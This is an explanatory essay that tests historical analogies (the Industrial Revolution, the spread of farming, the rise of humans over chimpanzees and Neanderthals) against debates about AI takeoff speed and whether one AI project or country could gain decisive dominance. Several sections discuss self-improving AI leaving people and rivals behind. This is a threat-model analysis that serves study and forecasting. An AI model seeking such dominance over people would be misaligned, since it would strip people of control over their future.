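Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil ran the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Raw power increased enormously, but growth also needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

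American output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to spending on research and development, and about half of the growth to giving workers more equipment. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. An AI that could do any job would therefore create most of its value outside laboratories.

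Erdil and Barnett also doubt that machines will take over research first. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. By the time machines can do all this, they will be able to do most ordinary jobs as well.

Erdil and Barnett think growth could become ten or more times faster than today once machines can replace workers across the economy. If world growth is now about 3 percent a year, a tenfold increase would bring it to about 30 percent, and the economy would double in less than three years.

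Erdil and Barnett's strongest argument against a single winner is that one laboratory could not get far ahead on its own by improving its AI software on a fixed stock of chips. They think it would soon run short of computing power for experiments, because ideas are a poor substitute for testing. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and equipment, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.7. If ideas and experiments were equally hard to substitute, improvement would stall before software became ten times more efficient. The laboratory would then need more chips, which would require more factories, more electricity and many suppliers.

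Nobody has a good estimate of that number for AI research, as Epoch AI concedes. If it is 1 or higher, the runaway could continue.

Erdil and Barnett expect a "diffuse" takeoff, by which they mean one that spreads across occupations and industries. Ownership could still be concentrated, since one company could in principle rent out machine workers to every industry. Their growth forecast also relies on increasing returns, where doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Forethought's route to domination by one country relies on increasing returns too.

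The three groups disagree about speed by a factor of ten or more. Christiano expects months to years, Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, and Erdil and Barnett expect machines to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades, with very fast growth at the end. All of them expect the gains to be widely spread, but for independent reasons. Christiano points to close competition, Narayanan and Kapoor to slow adoption, and Erdil and Barnett to the many physical inputs that growth needs. So evidence that AI is spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected would not refute Christiano's argument.

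### How far Britain pulled ahead

A good deal of historical evidence supports the comparison. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch published estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing, counting handicrafts as well as factory goods.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
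| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The early figures for Asia rest on thin evidence about how much people made by hand, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Britain, with two or three percent of the population, came to make almost a quarter of all the world's manufactured goods. The United States overtook it before 1900, and Germany did so before 1913.

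Britain's share of total world output, including farming and services, was much smaller. The economic historian Angus Maddison put it at about 5 percent in 1820, 9 percent in 1870 and 8 percent in 1913. Even at its peak, this share was far below the 50 percent at which Forethought thinks a country could outgrow all the others.

### Why the export bans failed

Britain tried to keep its methods to itself. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign industries. In 1774 it banned the export of tools and machines for making cotton and linen, and in the 1780s it extended the ban to other trades. Skilled workers could not emigrate freely until 1824. The ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843, although the government licensed the export of some machines from 1825.

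People took the knowledge abroad anyway, often by memory. Samuel Slater learned cotton spinning as an apprentice in Derbyshire, sailed for America in 1789, and had water-powered machines spinning in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in the early 1810s, memorized what he could of the power loom, and opened a factory in Massachusetts that spun and wove cotton under one roof. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son founded one of Europe's major engineering works there. In Germany, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a water-powered cotton mill near Düsseldorf in about 1784 and named it Cromford, after the English village whose mill he had copied.

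Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine in 1769, so German and American manufacturers needed 15 to 20 years to get it, despite the laws. Later inventions spread even faster. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, and Belgium and Germany had steam railways by the end of 1835.

Catching up in production took much longer than copying a machine. Bairoch also estimated manufacturing output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

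| Manufacturing per person (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| Belgium | 10 | 14 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 88 |
| United States | 9 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |

If we draw a straight line between his dates, the United States reached Britain's 1860 level in about 1897, Belgium in about 1903 and Germany in about 1905, all roughly 40 years behind. The United States then overtook Britain, while Belgium and Germany were still below Britain in 1913.

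Both sides can use this record. Britain lost its exclusive hold on each technique within a generation, as the dispersion view predicts. Yet it stayed well ahead in output per person for most of a century, because its rivals still had to open mines, train workers, build railways and find customers. For AI, much depends on whether a follower who has copied a model also needs a similarly long build-up. Kokotajlo thinks the English laws failed because far more secrets leak from a whole economy than from an AI project.

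### The countries that lost

The same table of manufacturing shares is the main evidence against finding the comparison reassuring. China and the Indian subcontinent made 53 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1800 and 8 percent in 1900. Their share fell partly because manufacturing grew elsewhere, but Bairoch's estimates also show that manufacturing output per person halved in China and fell even further in India as machine-made cloth displaced hand spinners and weavers.

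Historians call the gap that opened between the industrial countries and the rest the Great Divergence, after Kenneth Pomeranz's 2000 book. Pomeranz argued that the richest part of China, the lower Yangzi valley, was about as prosperous as England until the middle of the eighteenth century. In his account, England pulled away because it had coal in convenient places and could draw cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. Other historians think England was already ahead well before then. If Pomeranz is right, a fairly small difference at the start grew into very unequal power, and luck played a large part.

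The inequality was political as well as economic. Europeans and their descendants controlled roughly 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and about 84 percent by 1914. Just before the First World War, the British Empire alone ruled more than 400 million people, nearly a quarter of humanity. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Britain sent an iron steamship, the Nemesis, up Chinese rivers against forts and sailing junks that could do little to stop it.

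Industry doesn't explain all of this. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, and the East India Company took control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765, before factories made any difference. But steamships, railways, telegraphs and modern rifles made conquest much easier. Having no single winner did little to help most of the world, because several countries won and divided much of the rest among themselves.

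In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson treats Western Europe, rather than Britain, as the unit of the Industrial Revolution. This fits Bairoch's figures only in the long run. Between 1750 and 1830, Britain's share of world manufacturing grew fivefold, while the rest of Europe's rose only from about 21 to 25 percent. An observer in 1830 would have concluded that Britain was leaving its neighbors behind, but they made most of their gains later.

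Even if Hanson is right about the unit, it is unclear who would belong to it this time. The winning group in AI might be most of the world, the United States and its allies, or a handful of companies. People outside it could end up much worse off than Britain's neighbors did.

A reader of Hanson's post raised another difference, that workers displaced by industrial machines could find other jobs, whereas AI might take most of the economy out of human hands. This matters for dispersion because nineteenth-century factory owners and governments needed huge numbers of workers and soldiers, who could strike, vote or refuse to fight, and so ordinary people in the industrial countries had a way to claim part of the gains. Owners of machines that can do nearly everything would not need workers and soldiers in the same way.

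### The White House and a second divergence

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, applies the comparison to current policy in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It asks whether AI will open a second gap between countries if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The council considers only AI that can replace some human work but not all of it, except in a footnote. There it takes from a 2001 paper by Hanson a growth rate of 45 percent a year for an economy whose machines can do every human task. The other estimates it collects are of total rather than annual gains, mostly over about ten years, and range from around 1 percent to 45 percent of output. One study estimates that information technology raised American output by about 14 percent.

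The council compares AI spending with railroad spending. AI investment added to US output at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, while investment in American railroads peaked at 2.6 percent of output in 1854. These figures measure different things, and the council says it could not find an exact match for the railroad era.

Its figures on countries show a very uneven picture.

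| Measure | What the council reports |
|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | United States $109 billion, China $9 billion |
| Computing capacity for AI, May 2025 | United States about 74 percent of the world total |
| Large AI models, 2024 | United States 154 out of 331 |
| Gap between the best American model and the best Israeli one, late 2025 | 11 months, with five other countries in between |
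| ChatGPT traffic | United States 19 percent |
| All use of generative AI, 2024 | Middle-income countries 50 percent, low-income countries under 1 percent |

The United States dominates AI investment and computing capacity, but its lead in model quality is smaller, and most AI use is in other countries. The comparison of private investment exaggerates the American lead because it leaves out the Chinese government, which spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. The data on computing capacity may also exaggerate it, since they cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI clusters. But Chinese developers have trained almost all their models on American hardware, so the United States has more influence over its closest rival than the gap between their models suggests.

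The Council of Economic Advisers concludes that AI could greatly raise the output of countries that embrace it, but never says whether it expects a second Great Divergence. It spends the last pages of its paper arguing that the Trump administration's tax cuts, deregulation and energy policy will keep America ahead. The paper is partly advocacy, and it treats a divergence more as a competition to win than as a harm to prevent. Its data suggest that the poorest countries are the likely losers. They barely use AI, partly because many of their people lack electricity.

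The policy it describes is also quite unlike Britain's. Parliament tried to protect British industry by forbidding exports, while the administration wants American dominance "through technology exports". The European Union has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Toward China, however, American policy has been closer to Britain's since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

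## The agricultural revolution as the guide

Britain's government tried to protect the country's lead in industry, but nobody directed the agricultural revolution, which began before states existed. Yet farmers and herders ended up with most of the habitable land, and the few remaining foragers (people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants) mostly live where crops grow poorly. If the AI transition follows the same pattern, we should expect no single ruler to emerge, but we should also expect trouble for people who keep to the old way of life.

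### Many separate beginnings

People started farming independently in at least eleven parts of the world, according to *Let's go fishing*, an analysis of how small societies get their food. The oldest cereals with the physical marks of domestication are 11,000 to 12,000 years old and come from southwest Asia. *Unravelling domestication* reports that two wild grasses were turning into millet in northern China by about 6,500 years ago, and that rice was changing in a similar way in central China some 500 years later. Archaeologists often revise such dates, but the first farmers of southwest Asia seem to have started thousands of years before those in China, and they still did not reach China before people there began farming on their own. No group could have kept farming to itself, because so many others developed it independently.

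### How farmers outgrew foragers

Farming feeds many more people per acre than hunting in forest does, so farmers can live close together and stay in one place. Mothers who no longer carry small children from camp to camp can have babies more often, and the village grows. Once the nearby land is full, some young people clear new land a little farther out. Their numbers rise quickly there too, and they soon outnumber the foragers who were already there.

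Estimates of how far farmers outnumbered foragers vary. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, assume that farmers lived at 20 times the foragers' density. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, estimate from 67 ancient genomes that the farmers' effective population, roughly the number of people who pass on their genes, was about five times the foragers'.

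Farming could spread without making anyone's life better. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers associate the change to farming with poorer nutrition and more disease. A forager could have had good reasons to refuse to farm, and would still have lost land to farming neighbors who were less healthy but far more numerous.

### A kilometer a year

In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Cavalli-Sforza compared radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites across Europe with each site's distance from likely starting points in the Near East. They found that farming had advanced by about 1 kilometer a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the exercise with 735 sites and got 0.6 to 1.3 kilometers a year, with no overall tendency to speed up or slow down. At that pace farming took more than 3,000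 years, or about 100 generations, to reach northwest Europe.

Population growth and short moves are enough to produce this speed. In the model that Pinhasi and colleagues used,

speed = √(am/T) / (1 + aT/2)

Here a is the yearly growth rate on newly settled land, m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and T is the length of a generation. The denominator accounts for the years that children spend with their parents before moving away. Records of more recent farming peoples suggest growth of 2.9 to 3.5 percent a year, mobility of 900 to 2,200 square kilometers per generation, and generations of 29 to 35 years. These values give a speed of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometers a year, close to the observed range. They also imply that the population at the frontier doubled every 20 to 24 years. Over the farming era as a whole, doubling took about 900 years, because growth was this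 fast only while there was land to spare.

Pinhasi and colleagues took the match as support for migration, since no model of foragers learning from farmers had produced the right speed. In *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, Fort (2015) mapped the speed region by region from about 900 sites and concluded that farming spread by learning in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea, and by migration in places such as the Balkans and central Europe. But speed is weak evidence of how farming spread. When LaPolice and colleagues varied the amount of learning in their simulations within a realistic range, ancestry changed a great deal while the speed hardly changed, so ancient DNA is the better test.

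### Replacement and mixing in Europe

Between 6500 and 4000 BCE, descendants of farmers from what is now western Turkey spread through Europe and mixed with the foragers there. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, put the change in ancestry at 70 to 100 percent in most places.

To estimate how much foragers could have learned farming from nearby farmers, LaPolice and colleagues simulated individual people in Europe, each with a genome, who moved about, had children, competed for food, and died at ages taken from Neolithic skeletons. The learning rate that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 ancient Europeans was about 0.1 percent a year, meaning that at the frontier one farmer in a thousand converted one forager each year. Learning at that rate made farming spread only about 0.5 percent faster. A simulation without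 learning could explain the same ancestry if farmers and foragers chose partners from their own group more than 98 percent of the time.

Adding coastlines, mountains or faster travel along rivers hardly changed the estimate. It is still one average for a whole continent, and the model classifies everyone as either a farmer or a forager, though some communities both farmed and foraged.

The simulations also show that the genetic result could easily have been different. With a learning rate above 0.3 percent a year, farmers' ancestry would have fallen below half across most of the simulated land, even though migration still accounted for most of the spread. Small amounts of mixing add up because people from each settlement, including converts, found the next one.

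A high replacement figure is therefore weak evidence of how the foragers disappeared. Suppose farmers settled a valley and every forager there peacefully joined them. Forager ancestry would fall to about 5 percent if the farmers outnumbered the foragers twenty to one, and to about 17 percent at five to one. Both figures are within the range Olalde and colleagues report. Tsoupas and colleagues also infer that competition between the two groups was limited and that local mixing increased as they lived alongside each other.

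In Denmark the change to farming was abrupt. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* reports that newcomers brought farming and that nobody knows how the local foragers disappeared. One of the last people known to have the foragers' ancestry, Dragsholm Man, died nearly 6,000 years ago. His remains show that he ate a farmer's diet, and his grave goods belong to the farmers' culture. Although he was able to adopt the new way of life, few of the foragers seem to have left descendants among the farmers.

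### Foragers who became farmers

In central Anatolia, one of the first places to farm outside the Fertile Crescent, the local foragers mostly took up farming themselves rather than being replaced by immigrants. Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019), in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, compared DNA from a forager who lived there about 15,000 years ago with DNA from five farmers from about 8000 BCE. The farmers got roughly 90 percent of their ancestry from the forager's population. Koptekin, Dilek and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Anatolia*, lower the local share to about 65 percent and trace the rest to Upper Mesopotamia, so immigrants probably contributed more than the earlier estimate suggested.

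Farther west, Koptekin and colleagues found a person from about 7700 BCE with purely local ancestry, at a site where people had settled and used sickle blades. The evidence is a single poorly preserved genome, but it suggests that people copied their neighbors before mixing with them. From about 7000 BCE, people from the east joined the locals in new farming villages, and the descendants of both carried farming into Europe. The researchers also compared more than fifty features of village life, such as buildings and tools, across 16 settlements. Villages close to each other had similar cultures, but after accounting for distance, genetically similar villages were no more alike in culture than others.

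Foragers in what is now Tunisia adopted herding but apparently not crop farming. They kept sheep, goats and some cattle, and they went on eating land snails as their ancestors had. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) found that most of their ancestry remained local. By contrast, European farmers had supplied about 80 percent of the ancestry at a site in northern Morocco.

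The wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse were an exception within Europe. People there added some farming to hunting and fishing, and kept about half their forager ancestry some 3,000 years longer than people in most of the continent. Olalde and colleagues examined 43 men from these communities, and all of them had male lines typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lines came from farmers. Women from farming villages probably married into forager communities and brought their skills with them. Early farming methods worked poorly on the wet ground, which gave the locals time to choose what to adopt.

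| Place and period | Share of ancestry from earlier local people |
|---|---|
| Central Anatolia, about 8000 BCE | 65–90% |
| Tunisia (one site), about 5000–4400 BCE | 76–92% |
| Lower Rhine and Meuse, about 3800–2500 BCE | 40–50% |
| Most of Europe, 6500–4000 BCE | 0–30% |
| Northern Morocco (one site), about 5200 BCE | about 20% |
| Britain, after 2500 BCE | 0–10% |

The earlier local people in the last row were already farmers. Around 2500 BCE, migrants with ancestry from the eastern steppe largely replaced the Rhine-Meuse communities, and their descendants spread to Britain, where people had been farming for some 1,500 years. Although the British farmers had adopted the successful way of life, their share of the population's ancestry still fell by 90 to 100 percent. Genes alone can't show whether war, disease or something else was the cause.

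### A dominant way of life

Farming came to dominate the world, but no group of farmers ever held a decisive strategic advantage or could even have known how far farming had spread. The people at the frontier were looking for land a few kilometers away.

This kind of dominance leaves nobody to bargain with. A ruler can decide to share, stop, or leave some people alone, but nobody could have stopped the spread of farming, because a village that went back to foraging would soon have lost its fields to a neighboring one. The equivalent for AI would be a world in which no company or state rules, but all those that decline to rely on AI steadily lose ground to those that do.

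Foragers could hold out against farming for a long time where incoming farmers had little use for the land. In the northeast Baltic, according to *Parallel worlds and mixed economies*, foragers lived near farming communities for almost a thousand years without taking up farming. Their safety depended on the limits of early agriculture, which they could not control.

### Ideas, genes or groups

Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint a November 2008 post in which Hanson compares innovations by how unequally they rewarded competitors. He puts the origin of life at one extreme, because our form of life seems to have left no trace of any other. He writes that farming and industry had "much less variance". Yet a day earlier he had written that farmers displaced hunters just as humans displaced chimps. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that a few of the world's 4 million people took up farming and that their communities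 quickly came to make up most of humanity. That sounds like an enormous gain for a small group, so whether Hanson is right about farming's lower variance depends on what one counts.

If the competitors are ideas, farming won almost completely. A reader of his June 2008 post argued that farming spreads as an idea people can pass on, and that it may have practically wiped out competing ideas. But no single version of farming won, and wheat, rice and maize all still feed large parts of the world.

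Hanson's claim holds up best when we count genes, which gives a less lopsided result. Early farmers left far more descendants than most foragers, but the foragers did not vanish from the record as the rivals of our form of life did. LaPolice and colleagues put the foragers' contribution to present-day Europeans at 10 to 15 percent. In most of Europe, the first farmers' genes benefited enormously. The same reader had argued that nobody should expect this, because farming spreads from person to person, and that argument does fit the early stages in western Anatolia.

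The outcome was harsher for living groups. A band that dissolved into a farming village lost its territory and probably its language, even if every member survived and had children. By this measure, nearly all the foraging peoples of Europe lost. Many farming peoples later disappeared too, as in Britain, so no group was a lasting winner.

Hanson is therefore right that no small group took everything, but his explanation fits Europe poorly. He mainly credits leaking information, yet very few European foragers took up farming even though anyone could look at a field. More likely, no single group won because farming began in many places, spread slowly, and gave scattered farmers no way to act together. An AI project that could copy itself and coordinate its copies would not have that coordination problem.

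### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that farming "sets too low a standard" for judging what AI could do. He was answering Hanson's question about UberTool, an imaginary company with self-improving tools. He said the company's invention would have to be in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming did not belong on the list. He asked why an invention that honestly looked much bigger than farming shouldn't have at least as large an effect.

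Taken this way, farming gives a minimum for the effect of AI but no maximum. The minimum is high, since it includes the replacement of most of a continent's ancestry. But the argument depends on AI being the bigger innovation, which is part of what Hanson disputes. A bigger effect also need not be more concentrated.

The reader who called farming an idea wrote that AI is also an idea that can spread quickly, but that unlike farming it replaces brains, so it will compete with people themselves as well as with their methods. Dragsholm Man could take up farming because it required only a human brain and body. If machines come to do all work better than people can, learning the new methods will not be enough for people to keep up.

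## The rise of humans as the guide

Chimpanzees' survival already depends mostly on what people decide about forests and hunting. Between 170,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees live in the wild, compared with more than 8 billion people. They could not have kept up by copying human methods, because those methods need a human brain. If AI follows this pattern, the leader's advantage will be far bigger than anything farming or industry gave, and those left behind will have no way to catch up.

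Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the comparison, which he uses mainly as evidence about how intelligence works.

### History as search

In the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky treats the history of the universe as a history of search, meaning any process that finds rare, useful designs among the huge number of possible ones. For the first nine billion years or so, almost no search took place. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass on their features, so new stars were no more likely to be long-lived.

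Then the first replicator formed, a molecule or group of molecules that made copies of itself. Yudkowsky supposes that it had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming by accident. If it made ten billion copies, an observer sampling things at random would become ten billion times more likely to find one. He thinks the copying errors mattered much more than the number of copies. Natural selection began when a few faulty copies were better at copying themselves and became common, and errors in copying them produced further, similar designs. If someone had replaced several tons of early life with a few modern cells, there would have been less life by weight, but evolution would have been billions of years further along.

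Yudkowsky calls this the first takeover of the world, since every living thing descends from that replicator. Hanson accepted the history, except that he suspected life began before the Earth did. The case is an odd model of one actor defeating others, because the replicator had no competitors. Hardly any copies of it remain, and Yudkowsky grants that evolution took over rather than that particular molecule.

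The human brain was the second takeover. A cat learns all its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. Humans can design almost anything and can teach their children what they know, so their designs build up over time. Natural selection takes hundreds of generations to achieve anything, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

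### A third takeover

Yudkowsky argues that in both cases the method of search itself changed, which happens very rarely. Evolution produced dinosaurs, butterflies and cats without its own method improving. Sex was an exception, because it let selection combine useful genes from two parents. Human inventions have likewise left the brain mostly unchanged. Writing and science improved how people think, but a modern brain has the same parts as the first farmers' brains. The person who first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

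An AI that understood its own program could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing, and Yudkowsky thought the only earlier event of comparable size was the beginning of life. A weak AI would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain, but one just strong enough to make useful changes would improve at an increasing rate. He did not expect every boost to intelligence to have this effect. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could well believe that the economy would merely double every seven years or so.

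Hanson tested the theory against history. If changes in the method of search matter most, growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and less again with everything else. He found little support for this. The usual list of dramatic events in the fossil record has five entries, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them belong in the middle group and none in the top one. More recently, humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar factor. He also pointed out that an AI able to change itself might not know which changes would help.

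Yudkowsky answered that population is a poor measure of search. For example, a new type of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy will replace the old type, yet there may be fewer wolves afterward because the supply of rabbits is limited. That is a fair objection to Hanson's test, but it leaves the theory with little connection to the historical record. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect it to. Yudkowsky said that he needed only rough predictions, such as whether a smooth takeoff was likely, and that these need a looser fit to the data. His history shows that a new way of searching can have enormous effects, but it cannot show how long the next one would take.

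### Why chimpanzees did not join in

In "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years but have never seen intelligence. One predicts that talking apes will soon design complex machines. The other objects that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genes with these apes, so chimpanzees should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas and will take part in the new economy. The first observer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than it is worth, given what the chimpanzee can offer in return. Even the first observer's boldest prediction, that a billion years from now a machine with a thousand parts will be designed in only ten years, turns out to be too cautious.

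The dialogue is a good warning against dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd. But Yudkowsky wrote it knowing who was right, and he could have written a similar one about an invention that failed.

Hanson often contrasted genes, which rarely cross from one species to another, with ideas, which people can copy from each other, and he used this contrast to explain why chimpanzees did not share in humans' gains. He asked what barrier would keep an AI's improvements from reaching others. Yudkowsky replied that people could not install a better algorithm in their brains. This is a strong reason to expect humans to fall behind AI, but it does not show that one AI would leave other AIs behind.

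### What brain size can tell us

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues more carefully from the evolution of the brain. He says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though by the usual averages it is closer to three and a half times.

| Species | When it lived | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | about 390 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | about 450 cm³ |
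| *Homo erectus* | from 1.9 million to about 110,000 years ago | 600 to 1,200 cm³ |
| Neanderthal | from about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | about 1,450 cm³ |
| Modern human | from about 300,000 years ago | about 1,350 cm³ |

Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap between apes and humans to better "algorithms", the way the brain processes information. He argues that evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly, so humans would have appeared much sooner if a bigger ape brain were enough. The human brain is not a hundred times the size of an ape's, which rules out the pessimistic view that each modest gain in AI intelligence takes many times more computing power than the last.

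The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent, but extra thinking brought little benefit, evolution would favor a smaller brain that needed less food. Human ancestors instead evolved larger brains that used more energy. On this argument, better algorithms must have made each additional bit of brain more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total, because they get more light for their money.

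He also uses the timing. By his dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to become us. If intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, the later stage should have been the slower one. One could object that competition among early humans came to depend more on brains, and that this stronger selection hid the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did get stronger, but he thinks the mathematics of evolution limits how much this can explain. If a mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s in a population of N, then

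chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with a 3 percent reproductive advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population, which would take about 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years. A mutation with a tiny advantage would nearly always disappear. Since brains kept evolving, individual improvements must still have given more than a tiny advantage.

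Very slight mental advantages were still worth having for reproduction, apart from any use in solving problems. If people preferred the cleverest available partner, such an advantage could have led to many more children, a possibility Yudkowsky also allows for. Other fossils complicate his picture of steady gains because they suggest that larger brains were not an advantage everywhere. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of roughly 500 cm³, and the even smaller-brained *Homo floresiensis* survived in Indonesia until at least 60,000 years ago.

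It is also hard to predict from neuron counts or AI model size alone which increase will matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. Only the second increase led to a species that builds spaceships.

### Large brains, late success

For most of their history, humans with modern-sized brains were not especially powerful. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and these early humans' brains were already within today's size range. Brain shape kept changing and became fully modern only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The migration out of Africa that populated the rest of the world took place 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. When farming began, about 96 percent of the species' history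 had passed, and only a few million people were alive.

The delay looks short or long depending on the scale. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the roughly 500 million years since the first complex animals with the history of AI research since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years since the last ancestor humans shared with chimpanzees correspond to about one year of AI research, and by the same arithmetic 300,000 years correspond to about two weeks. The essay calls the comparison very forced, since there is no reason the two histories should run at the same relative speed.

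The long delay suggests the brain was necessary for world dominance but far from sufficient. A child born 100,000 years ago could probably have learned algebra, but nobody had invented it. People first had to accumulate tools and techniques and grow in number. An AI would start with a great advantage, since it can learn from everything people have written down. It would still need factories, laboratories and experiments for anything nobody has yet discovered.

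### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a better test case than chimpanzees for what happens between near equals. Their ancestors separated from ours about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, controlled fire and hunted big animals. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for several thousand years.

People whose ancestors come from outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people carry different pieces, and in 2014 the geneticists Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey put together about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome from the DNA of 665 living Europeans and East Asians. Even so, 2 percent is much less than the 10 to 15 percent that Europe's later foragers left after farmers arrived.

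The Neanderthals' disappearance may support Yudkowsky less strongly than it first seems to. Fewer than a hundred proteins differ consistently between Neanderthals and people today, so a small difference in design could have decided which kind of human survived. But chance could also explain the outcome, because there were never many Neanderthals, and they lived in small, scattered and often inbred groups that bad luck could wipe out. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman simulated bands of Neanderthals and modern humans that were equally capable, and found that a small, steady flow of migrants from Africa was enough to replace the Neanderthals eventually, purely by chance.

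Given the simulation, the disappearance of Neanderthals is by itself only weak evidence that modern humans had better brains. The simulation doesn't prove that the two were equal, and modern humans may well have had better tools or larger social networks. But modern humans didn't always prevail. They were living in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but by 60,000 years ago Neanderthals occupied the area.

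### Evolution was selecting for something else

Christiano gave the most influential reply to the comparison with chimpanzees. He argues that natural selection favored chimpanzees that were good at being chimpanzees, not ones that were good at science, technology or passing on knowledge. Quite simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all three, but evolution didn't make those changes until they happened to help individuals have more offspring. AI progress should be smoother, he argues, because AI companies want useful machines from the start and will make such changes as soon as they find them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, so its sales soar overnight when it finally opens one.

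Yudkowsky answers that nothing selected human ancestors for nuclear engineering either. They evolved to chip stone axes and outwit each other, and the same kind of brain later built nuclear reactors. A small change in design can therefore produce a wide range of abilities at once. He agrees that the path should look somewhat different when engineers aim for general ability, but sees no reason it must be smooth.

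In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, which Ngo thought 50 percent likely. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement, which he thought 30 percent likely. A reader pointed out that if Christiano needs both claims, and they are independent, his reply has only a 15 percent chance of being right. Ngo himself thought the argument had become too detailed to rely on heavily, and moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff.

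Another reader, Rohin Shah, objected to the second claim. He argued that developers don't have to find every improvement as long as they judge their systems by usefulness, which evolution did not select for. He compared it to a physicist who studies no abstract algebra for years, then needs it and learns it quickly. The sudden progress reflects a change in what the physicist was trying to learn, so we can infer little about algebra from it.

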